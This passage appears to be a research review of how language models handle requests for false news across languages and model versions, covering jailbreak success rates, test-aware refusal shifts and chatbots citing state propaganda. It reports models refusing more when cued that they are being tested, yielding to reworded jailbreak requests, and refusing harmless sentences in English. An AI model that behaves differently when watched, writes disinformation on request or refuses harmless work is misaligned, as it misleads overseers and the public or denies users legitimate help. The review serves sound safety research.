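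### Two studies with smaller or less direct gaps

Leite and colleagues asked eight models to write articles for readers from different countries and generations, and found much smaller differences between languages. Without a reader profile, compliance was 75.6% in English, 76.5% in Russian, 80.3% in Hindi and 80.7% in Portuguese. With a profile, compliance in all four languages was between 80.4% and 84.0%, and English had the second-highest rate.

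The most likely reason is that the requests stayed in English. Leite and colleagues took English requests from earlier studies and added a short instruction naming the language of the article, whereas Khan and colleagues translated the whole request. When models refused or added a warning in the AI-TRAITS experiment, they mostly did so in English, even if the article was to be in Hindi or Russian. This suggests that they were responding to an English request, to which their English refusal training applies directly. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, since writing the request in another language may weaken refusals more than asking in English for an article in that language.

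In that study, Russian accounted for the most refusals in every model except Mistral, where it accounted for the fewest. Grok refused very rarely, and only in Russian. The researchers infer that Portuguese and Hindi have weaker protection. But their chart appears to show each language's share of a model's refusals, and the dataset has twice as many articles in Russian and English as in Portuguese and Hindi, so Portuguese and Hindi would have fewer refusals even if the rates were identical. Russian and English can be compared fairly, and Russian had more refusals.

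It's not clear that the Russian language was responsible. Leite and colleagues paired each language with particular countries, and the Russian articles were addressed to readers in Russia and Ukraine. A model could be more careful about propaganda for those readers because of the war, whatever language they read. The study can't separate the effect of the language from that of the audience, because it never requested an article in English for a Ukrainian or in Russian for an American.

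*JailNewsBench* covers 22 languages, but its abstract and results section contradict each other. According to the abstract, models defended significantly worse against false news in English and about the United States. According to the results section, defences were strongest for the United States and stronger in English-speaking regions than elsewhere. The results section is the better guide. According to the introduction, scores were lower for English and American news, and a low score means a less harmful article, so the abstract's claim may come from misreading low scores as weak defences.

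Kaneko and colleagues ranked the regions by the average harmfulness of the articles that models wrote, after removing refusals, so the ranking does not show how often models refused. A model could refuse equally often in Japan and the United States and still write milder articles about American news. The paper gives no compliance rates by region or language.

For the 26 regions that don't use English, Kaneko and colleagues also translated the news and the instructions into English. If language had been the main reason for the weaker defences, the harmfulness scores should have fallen towards those of English-speaking regions. Some rose and others fell, all by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the paper reports no significant change. The subject of the news may therefore matter more than the language, at least for how harmful the articles are.

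### Why the gaps differ in size

The table brings together the compliance rates from the tests of false news.

| Test | What changed | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, ChatGPT-3.5 | The whole request | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 in both Chinese scripts |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o | The whole request | 86% | 64% to 97% |
| Khan and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | The whole request | 80% | 79% to 99% |
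| Khan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | The whole request | 76% | 87% to 96% |
| Leite and colleagues, no reader profile | The language of the article | 76% | 77% to 81% |
| Leite and colleagues, with a reader profile | The language of the article | 83% | 80% to 84% |

High compliance in English limits how much higher compliance can be in other languages. If a model already writes 86% of the articles in English, switching languages can add at most 14 percentage points. In 2023, ChatGPT refused most of NewsGuard's English requests, so a much larger increase was possible.

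The difference looks larger when the same data are expressed as refusals. GPT-4o refused about 14% of requests in English and 3% in Urdu, so switching to Urdu removed about four-fifths of its refusals. This relative drop is the better measure of whether refusal training works in Urdu, but the difference is trivial for a propagandist. If every attempt in a given language has the same chance of success, an article takes an average of 1.17 attempts in English and 1.03 in Urdu.

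Some of the variation comes from how studies define compliance. Leite and colleagues separated out disclaimers and malformed outputs, while Khan and colleagues did not. The choice of languages also matters. Russian, Portuguese and Hindi have far more text online than Igbo or Nepali, and a study limited to well-supported languages may miss the ones where refusals fail.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) swapped parts of harmful requests between English and Spanish or Chinese and measured the effect on refusals in four models. The estimated effect ranged from 0.5 to 13.7 points for Spanish and from −0.5 to 5.3 points for Chinese. Only the 13.7-point effect, in a Mistral model, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A study that tested only one of these models would probably have found a clear language effect only if it had chosen the Mistral model.

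### Tests of newer models

No published test appears to have given the same false news requests to the strongest models of late 2026 in several languages. The newest model in the multilingual false news tests is GPT-5, in *JailNewsBench*, and its results by language measure harmfulness. *InfoOps Bench* covers newer models, but only in English. Language could matter most for these newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 9% of requests in *InfoOps Bench*, so its refusal rate could fall much further in another language than GPT-4o's could.

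Tests of other harmful requests are more recent, and most find weaker refusals outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) relied on people to label the replies and found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The gap varied with the kind of harm.

The gap seems to have nearly disappeared for one strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, reports that 97.84% of the model's replies to requests that broke the company's rules were harmless, with minimal differences between seven languages. Requests for false news are a harder case, though, because they often look like ordinary writing tasks.

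A model that refuses less often in one language is sometimes behaving better in that language. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 neutral sentences about various social groups, and the model refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refusals involved race or ethnicity. The sentences were harmless, so the model behaved better in Swahili. The paper suggests that certain English words trigger the refusals. If so, the model may also fail to refuse harmful requests in Swahili, but this test did not include any.

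The labelling problem also persists. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports low refusal rates for unsafe requests in most of the ten African languages tested, and higher rates for English translations of the same requests. When the researchers replaced an existing refusal classifier with their own, they found more refusals in the African languages. They suggest that the existing classifier may have been cutting off long texts. Part of the apparent gap was therefore probably a measurement error.

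*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) shows that even the direction of the gap depends on the model. Several open-weight models received harmful requests in English and five Indian languages, with cues suggesting either ordinary use or a test. The table shows refusal rates, so a higher figure means a more cautious model.

| Language | Gemma-3-27B, in use | Gemma-3-27B, told of a test | Qwen3-32B, in use | Qwen3-32B, told of a test |
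|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.9% | 87.9% | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| Hindi | 79.9% | 91.5% | 76.4% | 89.4% |
| Bengali | 76.4% | 91.0% | 70.4% | 89.4% |
| Tamil | 74.9% | 87.9% | 64.8% | 88.4% |
| Telugu | 91.5% | 94.0% | 66.8% | 85.9% |
| Kannada | 93.0% | 98.0% | 63.8% | 88.9% |

Gemma refused more often in every Indian language than in English, and Qwen refused less often. Without a comparison on harmless requests, it's hard to know whether Gemma's higher refusal rate in Kannada was specific to harmful requests or applied to requests of every kind.

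The cues also changed the size of the gap. Qwen refused 17 points less often in Kannada than in English when the cues suggested ordinary use, but only about 3 points less often when it was told explicitly of a test. If other models behave the same way, a benchmark that is recognizable as a test will make refusals seem more even across languages than they are for ordinary users.

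## Have refusals become more reliable in newer models?

At least in English, some chatbots now refuse to write well-known health hoaxes that they would have written in 2023. Others still write them, and one popular chatbot stopped refusing them within 12 weeks. The clearest evidence comes from giving the same requests to successive versions of a model, because otherwise a change in the requests can look like a change in the model. Few researchers have done this with false news, and most of their results are for models from 2023.

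### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In January 2023, NewsGuard's analysts asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for texts supporting 100 false narratives. In March they made the same requests to the newer GPT-4. Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023), in *Misinformation Monitor*, report that GPT-3.5 produced such texts for 80 of the narratives and GPT-4 for all 100.

Disclaimers also became rarer, falling from 51 with GPT-3.5 to 23 with GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore wrote 77 texts without a warning. GPT-3.5 wrote between 29 and 49, because the article doesn't make clear how many of its 51 disclaimers were in the 20 replies that didn't support the narrative. Either way, the number of texts without a warning rose by more than the headline increase from 80 to 100.

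OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Both results can be true, because OpenAI's figure covered disallowed content in general. A model could become laxer about false news and still improve its overall score by becoming much stricter about other kinds of harm.

NewsGuard tested GPT-4 again in August 2023 and got 98 false texts out of 100, down from 100 in the earlier test. The new test used a different random sample of narratives, so the small drop doesn't show that refusals improved.

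In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) compared four OpenAI models from the same period. They asked the models for social media posts on 11 topics, such as climate change and vaccine safety, and two of the researchers checked all 19,800 replies. When requests were worded neutrally, disinformation appeared in 67% of replies from davinci-002, 86% from davinci-003, 77% from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 99% from GPT-4.

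These differences between versions depend heavily on the prompt. Changing only the tone of the request moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's compliance rate between 28% and 94%. Changing a background instruction raised its rate for neutral requests from 77% to 96%, which reduced its gap with GPT-4 from 22 points to 4.

A model can also change without being renamed. Vykopal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's refusals and disclaimers fell from 25 to 15 of 120 requests during 2023, and they attribute the drop to further training by OpenAI. That is plausible, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the model had not changed, and the March run was a preliminary version of the experiment.

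### Better writing or weaker refusals

A new version can be more useful to a propagandist because it refuses less often, writes better, or both. NewsGuard's comparison shows both changes in GPT-4. When asked for an article claiming that a school shooting was staged, both versions wrote one, but GPT-4's was better written. It was about twice as long, included specific details and had no disclaimer.

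The number of usable articles depends on both:

usable articles = requests × share accepted × share of accepted articles that are good enough

A newer model can refuse more often than its predecessor and still produce more usable disinformation if its articles are better. Suppose an older model accepts 80 of 100 requests and half of its articles are good enough to publish, which gives 40 usable articles. If its successor refuses twice as often, accepting only 60 requests, but 95% of its articles are good enough, it produces 57 usable articles.

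A model's limited ability can also lower its compliance rate. Vinay and colleagues counted any reply with accurate information as a failure to produce disinformation, whether the model had objected to the request or misunderstood it. Some of davinci-002's failures may therefore reflect weak instruction-following. If so, the rise in compliance from 67% with davinci-002 to 86% with davinci-003 is partly due to greater ability.

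Williams and colleagues found that Llama 3 refused far fewer requests for election disinformation than Llama 2, but it also stopped refusing harmless questions about elections. Llama 2 had been over-sensitive to the whole subject, so some of its refusals were not evidence that it could recognise disinformation. The models also differed in size as well as version, since the Llama 3 they tested had 70 billion parameters and the Llama 2 had 13 billion.

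In the most recent comparison, from *InfoOps Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol complied more often than the older GPT-5.4 Mini (44% against 34%). Here too, the models differ in size class as well as age, so either could explain the gap.

### Health hoaxes in 2023 and 2025

The longest series of tests concerns health disinformation. In September 2023, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (*Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, *BMJ*, 2024) sent each of five chatbots 40 direct requests for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. If a chatbot refused these, they sent it 80 more requests using two common jailbreaks. They repeated a smaller version of the test twelve weeks later.

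In November 2025, a team including some of the same researchers tested the successors of the five chatbots and added Grok (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*). They made 30 direct requests and 60 indirect ones, covering six hoaxes, including the original two. The indirect requests used the same two types of jailbreak as before. The table shows how many requests produced disinformation. Its December 2023 column covers direct requests about the original two hoaxes.

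| Chatbot | September 2023, direct | December 2023, direct | November 2025, direct | November 2025, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40 of 40 | Refused | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude | 0 of 40 | Refused | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Bard, later Gemini | 37 of 40 | Complied | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Copilot | 0 of 40 | Complied | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Llama | 36 of 40 | Complied | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |
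| Grok | – | – | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |

ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both ran on GPT-4 in 2023, but between September and December, ChatGPT began refusing direct requests for disinformation while Copilot began complying with them. Jailbreaks still worked on ChatGPT in December. Copilot had refused all 120 requests in September, including the jailbreaks. Menz and colleagues think Copilot originally had extra safeguards around the model. They found no public record of what developers had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft weakened those safeguards on purpose.

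Claude's refusals came from the model itself. The researchers used Claude 2 through Poe, a website that offers many models, but it refused just as consistently on Anthropic's own site. Llama 2 wrote the posts on Poe, so the website was not blocking them.

Modi and colleagues describe Copilot as getting worse between 2023 and 2025, going from refusing every direct request to fulfilling almost half. That is true if the comparison starts in September 2023. But Copilot was already complying by December 2023, so the decline took 12 weeks, and Copilot may have behaved slightly better in 2025 than it did that December.

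ChatGPT's improvement is also less dramatic than it looks in the table. In September 2023, 37 of its 40 posts carried a disclaimer saying that the content was fictional or that readers should check with a doctor. Menz and colleagues reasonably counted these posts anyway, since the disclaimers came at the end and were easy to delete. Modi and colleagues did not count posts with a clear disclaimer as disinformation, and under that rule ChatGPT's 2023 score could have been as low as 3 out of 40. Bard added a disclaimer to only 3 of its 37 posts, so its improvement on direct requests doesn't depend on which rule is used.

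However, Gemini 3.0 Pro, the model behind Bard's successor, fulfilled 97% of the indirect requests. A test with only direct requests would have placed it alongside Claude and ChatGPT. Modi and colleagues conclude that Gemini responded more to a request's phrasing than to its substance. This resembles the effect of the "fake news" label in *JailNewsBench*.

The perfect scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are impressive, particularly on the indirect requests. But with 90 requests each, their true failure rates could still be as high as about 3%, or higher if requests about the same hoax tend to succeed or fail together. The hoaxes are also famous, and the *BMJ* paper had been public since March 2024, so developers had time to train their models on these topics. Less familiar falsehoods are harder to recognise. GPT-5, the version before GPT-5.1, wrote about half of the unlabelled articles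 in that test.

Modi and colleagues tried each request once, but a propagandist can keep trying. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports a test that allowed four consecutive rounds of attempts to get health disinformation. The most resistant model, a version of GPT-4o used through Copilot, kept refusing in only 15 of 50 cases. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two open-weight Chinese models, wrote nearly everything requested.

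### From refusals to safer answers

While researchers were counting refusals, OpenAI changed how it trains its models to handle potentially harmful requests. Earlier refusal training taught a model to either answer in full or decline, mostly according to how harmful the request looked. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completion, which bases training on the safety of the answer instead of the request. The model should give as much help as it can without producing harmful content. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the safeguards of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, as largely the same.

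For false news, a safe completion could be an article that reports a rumour and explains why it is false, or a post that makes a weaker claim than the user wanted. Both withhold what a propagandist asked for without refusing. In *InfoOps Bench*, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote softened posts but never refused outright, so a study that sorted replies only into refusals and compliance could report that the model had no protection.

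Williams and colleagues had already used the label "soft-refuse" for replies that neither declined nor did what the user wanted. Across their 13 models, these made up 17.5% of replies about Members of Parliament and 21.4% of those about voting, more than outright refusals in both cases. But many came from old models that were probably too weak to follow the request, so the label can cover both an incompetent reply from a 2019 model and a deliberately cautious one from a 2026 model.

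The new approach suits requests for false news in one respect, because judging the answer makes the user's intent less important. But the model still has to detect that the claim is false. If it doesn't, it will treat a fluent article about an invented local scandal as a safe answer.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, uses the safe completion rate as its main measure for harmful requests. A reply passes if neither its content nor any action the model takes breaks OpenAI's policies. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in all these tests and refused fewer harmless requests. These results cover harmful requests in general, so they don't show whether the same is true for false news. If it is, developers can reduce disinformation without turning away more journalists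 and novelists.

The card's jailbreak tests cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. The card has separate sections on users under 18, images and health, but none of its headings under model safety or robustness concerns elections, influence operations or languages other than English. The same is true of the headings in two updates from October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The general tests may include some requests for disinformation, but none of the three documents gives a separate figure for how often the models fulfil them, in English or any other language.

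Anthropic compared seven languages for Claude Mythos Preview, but its results combine many kinds of harm. They could therefore hide a weakness in refusing requests for false news, as OpenAI's 82% figure did in 2023.

OpenAI has also stopped treating persuasion as one of its most serious risks. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets which dangerous abilities the company measures before releasing a model, originally tracked four: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

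Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the abilities covered by its framework. Both companies' decisions concerned models that could change people's minds on a large scale. Neither is evidence of how often a model will write a false article on request, a task that doesn't require unusual persuasive ability.

Leaving a risk off the list matters because outside testers pay most attention to the risks on it. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives an example from biology. SecureBio tested an early variant of the model with its separate biological filters switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, although its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had refused them under similar conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, and before the model's release on November 17, OpenAI supplied an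 updated variant that refused every request on the test.

The variants with all their safeguards switched on had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably never have noticed the problem. But the problem shows that a newer model can lose refusals its predecessor had, even in an area its developer watches closely. A similar loss of refusals to write false news could easily go unnoticed, as Copilot's loss might have if Menz and colleagues had not tested it again after 12 weeks.

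### Why the scores do not form one trend

The drop from 100% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 51% for GPT-5 in *JailNewsBench* and 0% for GPT-5.1 in the health test could come entirely from differences in the requests, so it doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. NewsGuard asked for texts about well-known conspiracy theories, Kaneko and colleagues asked for altered versions of real news, and Modi and colleagues asked about six health hoaxes.

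The studies also classify outputs differently. A false article with a clear warning at the end counts as misinformation for NewsGuard and as a generated post for Menz and colleagues, but not as disinformation for Modi and colleagues. OpenAI would judge the same article by its own policies. It warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with those for GPT-6 Astra, because its policies, graders and test questions have changed.

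Even results from a single system card can exaggerate progress. OpenAI built its main tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its jailbreak tests from attacks designed to beat earlier models. Suppose two models each fail 10% of all requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 90%, although neither is safer. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score low on the jailbreak test partly for this reason. GPT-6 Astra may well be much harder to jailbreak, but the gap in scores overstates the improvement by an unknown amount.

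System cards and outside studies often test different things as well. OpenAI runs its main tests without the filters used in its products, while Modi and colleagues tested the chatbots as the public gets them. Products built on similar models can behave very differently. In November 2025, ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.1 and wrote none of the health hoaxes, while Copilot ran on GPT-5 and wrote two-thirds of them.

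Refusals may soon also depend on who is asking. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI describes this as a measure for knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses, and doesn't mention false news. If developers extend it to propaganda, a researcher with a new account will no longer be able to measure how the model responds to a known propagandist.

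## Do chatbots repeat false news more often in some languages?

In February 2025, NewsGuard published an audit of ten leading chatbots in seven languages. The chatbots did worst in Russian and best in French. Most of the questions were written as if from users who wanted to know what had happened, so refusals affect the results less than in experiments that request false articles.

NewsGuard tests chatbots on false claims that it has already debunked, prompting them about each claim as three kinds of user. A neutral user asks whether the claim is true, a believing user assumes it is true and asks for details, and a malicious user asks for material that spreads it. For example, when the false claim is that eight million Taiwanese signed a petition to impeach their president, the neutral user asks whether millions signed it and the believing user asks how many did.

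NewsGuard's *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025) gives these failure rates:

| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 39% |
| French | 34% |

NewsGuard announced that chatbots spread misinformation more readily in languages other than English. Its rates support this for Russian, Chinese and Spanish, but chatbots did about as well in German as in English, and better in Italian and French.

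The rates also overstate how often users received a falsehood. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts an answer as a failure if it contains a false claim or gives no real answer, so a chatbot that declines to discuss the news scores as badly as one that repeats a falsehood. The unrounded percentages fit 300 answers per language, or 30 per chatbot, which suggests that a third of the answers were to prompts written in the voice of a malicious user. If so, the rates combine misinforming people who ask about the news with helping people who want to deceive others.

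NewsGuard has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots repeat false claims, because it sells AI companies access to its database of such claims and its ratings of news sites, for use in training and filtering. That doesn't mean its analysts mislabelled the answers, but the audit is hard for anyone else to repeat because the claims come from a private database.

### Later audits

NewsGuard's next comparison of languages avoids some of these problems. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin on ten false claims that favour China. They report results for prompts written in neutral and believing voices separately from those in a malicious voice, and count only answers that gave false information. The chatbots gave false information 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.

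That is a gap of about 20 answers out of 220, spread over only ten claims. The results for single chatbots are even less reliable, because each answered only 20 of these questions per language. Meta AI had the widest relative gap, with two wrong answers in English (10%) and five in Mandarin (25%). ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly better in Mandarin than in English. The audit's list of models names Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, as the 2025 list did, so it is unclear which versions the analysts used.

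The subject of the claim made more difference than the language of the question:

| False claims about | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

Chatbots were more likely to give a falsehood when asked in English about Taiwan than when asked in Mandarin about the West. Lin and Blachez think this is because few international outlets cover Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media as the main source.

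The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard got more encouraging results in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In July 2026, researchers asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the false premise.

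NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI's answer to a question about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France did not meet this standard. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

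NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, and an AI answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

NPR asked all its questions in English, so its result can't show whether chatbots have improved in Russian or Chinese. It also can't be compared with the 43% failure rate for English in 2025, because NPR left out the malicious voice and used different stories and chatbots. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. This is a fair objection to every test of this kind, since a failure rate on known propaganda is weak evidence of how often a chatbot is wrong about the news in general.

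### What models know without searching

Most of these chatbots search the web before they answer. A benchmark from Estonia tests models without web access, so it measures only what they learned in training.

The Institute of the Estonian Language, a state-funded body, includes a test of resistance to propaganda among the six benchmarks on its public leaderboard. Its *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* ("yardstick for language models") publishes the scores and methods as open data. In the first large round, described in The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the institute put 75 questions to 60 models in Estonian, English and Russian. The questions covered 14 propaganda narratives and used neutral, biased or manipulative wording. One narrative, according to Trabucchi's *European AI and the propaganda test*, is the claim that Russia is legitimately evacuating Ukrainian children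 from war zones.

Anthropic's models took the top places, led by Claude Fable 5 with a score of 95.2. All four models from the French company Mistral scored below 40%, and the most advanced of them came 47th. Claude Opus 4.5, also an Anthropic model, graded the answers and may have given higher scores to those phrased like its own. But disinformation experts from the Estonian blog Propastop validated its grading, and a bias of this kind is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

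Mistral replied that the institute had tested its raw models, without the filters in its finished products. But NewsGuard tested Mistral's Vibe chatbot, which has a list of blocked websites, and Vibe still repeated 38% of the pro-China claims, one of the worst results in that audit.

The institute also warns that simpler and cheaper models often do worse in Estonian, and that using unsuitable ones could spread more misleading information, according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). A school or public office that picks a model based on its price or its English could choose an unsuitable one without noticing.

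Training text can also carry a government's point of view. Lin and Blachez cite a study of a widely used open training dataset, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Almost a quarter of the dataset's text about Chinese leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with the phrasing of state-coordinated media. NPR reports that the study also found models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English, and that the same pattern appeared for other countries with little media freedom. Similarly, NewsGuard's audit found stock phrases of Chinese propaganda in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones. Many of these answers contained no false claim, so counting falsehoods misses this kind of influence.

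### What a search brings back

A chatbot that searches the web usually finds different pages when the same question is asked in different languages. When asked in English about the petition against Taiwan's president, Mistral's chatbot answered that there was no credible evidence of it. In Mandarin, it answered that millions had signed, and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Chatbots in that audit cited the Chinese-language sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times in their Mandarin answers, but cited no Sputnik site in their English answers.

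The largest study of this effect, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), covers Latvia's parliamentary election of October 2026. The study, from NATO's centre for strategic communications in Riga, collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. The questions, 54 in each language, covered subjects such as candidates, history and minority rights. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones.

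The Russian answers cited such sources more often than the Latvian answers did for 52 of the 54 questions, so a few bad questions don't explain the gap. The problem doesn't affect every minority language. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a similar study of Sweden's election, in which hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of Russian answers but in fewer than 1% of Arabic and Somali ones. Chatbots that search in Russian find the news that Russia has spent decades producing for Russian speakers abroad.

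The companies' choices matter as well. Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers, compared with 16.8% for OpenAI's search, although both could search the same web. Shortly before the election, Claude almost entirely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, possibly because Anthropic had changed its search or filters. Such changes quickly make rankings outdated. Gemini was the most neutral of the five chatbots tested in Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), though that test used only four questions.

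An answer that cites a hostile source can still be accurate. Claude, for example, used Russia's election commission as a source on Latvia's electoral system, which is odd but harmless if the description is right. Propastop reports that answers to factual questions were mostly accurate. The risk is greater on disputed subjects. When chatbots were asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, up to 80% of answers cited hostile sources. Only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most common hostile state media identified them as such.

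Chatbots repeat false news more often on topics with little or no mainstream coverage, a gap that researchers call a data void. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such topics. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral in 71%. The researchers looked for topics where models were likely to fail, so these are worst-case rates.

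Even so, the result contrasts strikingly with the Estonian benchmark, where Claude models came first and Mistral's came near the bottom. The Claude versions differ, but the most likely explanation is that training helps a model recognise familiar propaganda but does little to help it judge an obscure story, which it can check only against the pages it finds. A chatbot can sometimes find the missing evidence by searching in another language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR about conspiracy theories that only a Turkish source had debunked. The chatbot found that source and summarised it for him in English.

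### When sources in two languages disagree

If a search returns a false report in Russian and a true one in English, the model has to choose between them or point out the conflict. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested 12 models on this choice in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

The researchers gave each model a bundle of real news articles, up to about 25,000 words long, with two contradictory invented sentences hidden in it, each in a different language. For instance, one sentence named John Delcroft as the original singer of a made-up band, and the other named John Ashwren. The model then had to name the singer. The researchers repeated each test with the two languages swapped. If the model picked the name given in English both times, its answer depended on the language.

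The models almost never reported the conflict. GPT-5.2 gave both names in 13 of 2,400 tests with the longest bundles and in none with the shortest. The question asked for only a name, which discouraged comment, but the models still didn't mention most conflicts in a smaller set of tests without that instruction.

When language decided the answer, the models usually chose another language over Russian. GPT-5 mini chose English over Russian 93 times and Russian over English 4 times. The models could find answers in bundles written entirely in Russian, so poor Russian doesn't explain the pattern. The amount of training text in each language is also a poor explanation, since models often chose Turkish over English.

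Östling and Kurfalı write that factors other than language settled at least 90% of cases, but they seem to have used the wrong total. They compare the 97 English–Russian cases that language decided for GPT-5 mini with 1,200, the number of comparisons across all ten language pairs. Their design gives 120 comparisons per pair, so language decided about 81% of that model's choices between English and Russian. Among the results for the longest bundles, this was the highest count for any model and language pair, and language mattered less elsewhere.

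Chatbots did worst in Russian in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, even though a bias against Russian text ought to protect people from Russian propaganda. One plausible reason is that many models also favour text in the language of the question. GPT-5 nano, for example, chose the Russian version almost only when the question was in Russian. Another is that a search in Russian may return only Russian pages, leaving no English version to prefer. The experiment can't show which reason matters more. It mostly used small models, with reasoning at its lowest setting, and none of its invented facts were political.

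### Text written for models to repeat

Some researchers suspect that propagandists now publish text mainly for AI systems to absorb in training or find in a search, a practice known as "LLM grooming". They mainly suspect the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media, pro-Kremlin bloggers and Telegram posts. Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* puts the network's output at 3.5 million articles in 2024 and reports that NewsGuard found 207 false claims on its sites. The network is still active. According to the Global Disinformation Index (2026), Propastop examined 1,799 articles in August 2026 that the Estonian branch had published in three months, and found recycled material there too.

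This shows how much text there is but not its purpose. Baltic Sentinel's reporters posed as a Tallinn resident who wanted to spread propaganda and wrote to the network. They treated the lack of a reply as further evidence that the network mainly aims to manipulate chatbots. An unanswered message is weak evidence of that, and a network like this might also want to climb search rankings or impress its sponsors with large numbers.

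The Latvian study counts against the idea that the Pravda network has much effect. Pravda sites made up just 1% of the references to hostile sources. The chatbots relied far more on openly Russian institutions, such as the foreign ministry and Sputnik. The source they cited most was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. These publishers have human readers and would exist without chatbots. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found no increase in hostile sources before the election, when a campaign aimed at voters should have peaked. They mainly blame how the chatbots select sources.

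Citations can't settle the matter, though, because models don't cite their training data, and the study did not fully examine what that data contained. Copying a claim many times could also influence a model even if the copies are rarely cited. Östling and Kurfalı describe earlier research in which repetition led models to prefer a claim from unreliable sources over one from a credible source. A Latvian election also attracts plenty of genuine reporting, so the Pravda network may have more influence on subjects that few others cover.

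On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims. The video's makers may have intended to influence chatbots, but chatbots could have repeated its claims even if it was meant only for Texas voters.

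## Why does refusal training carry over unevenly between languages?
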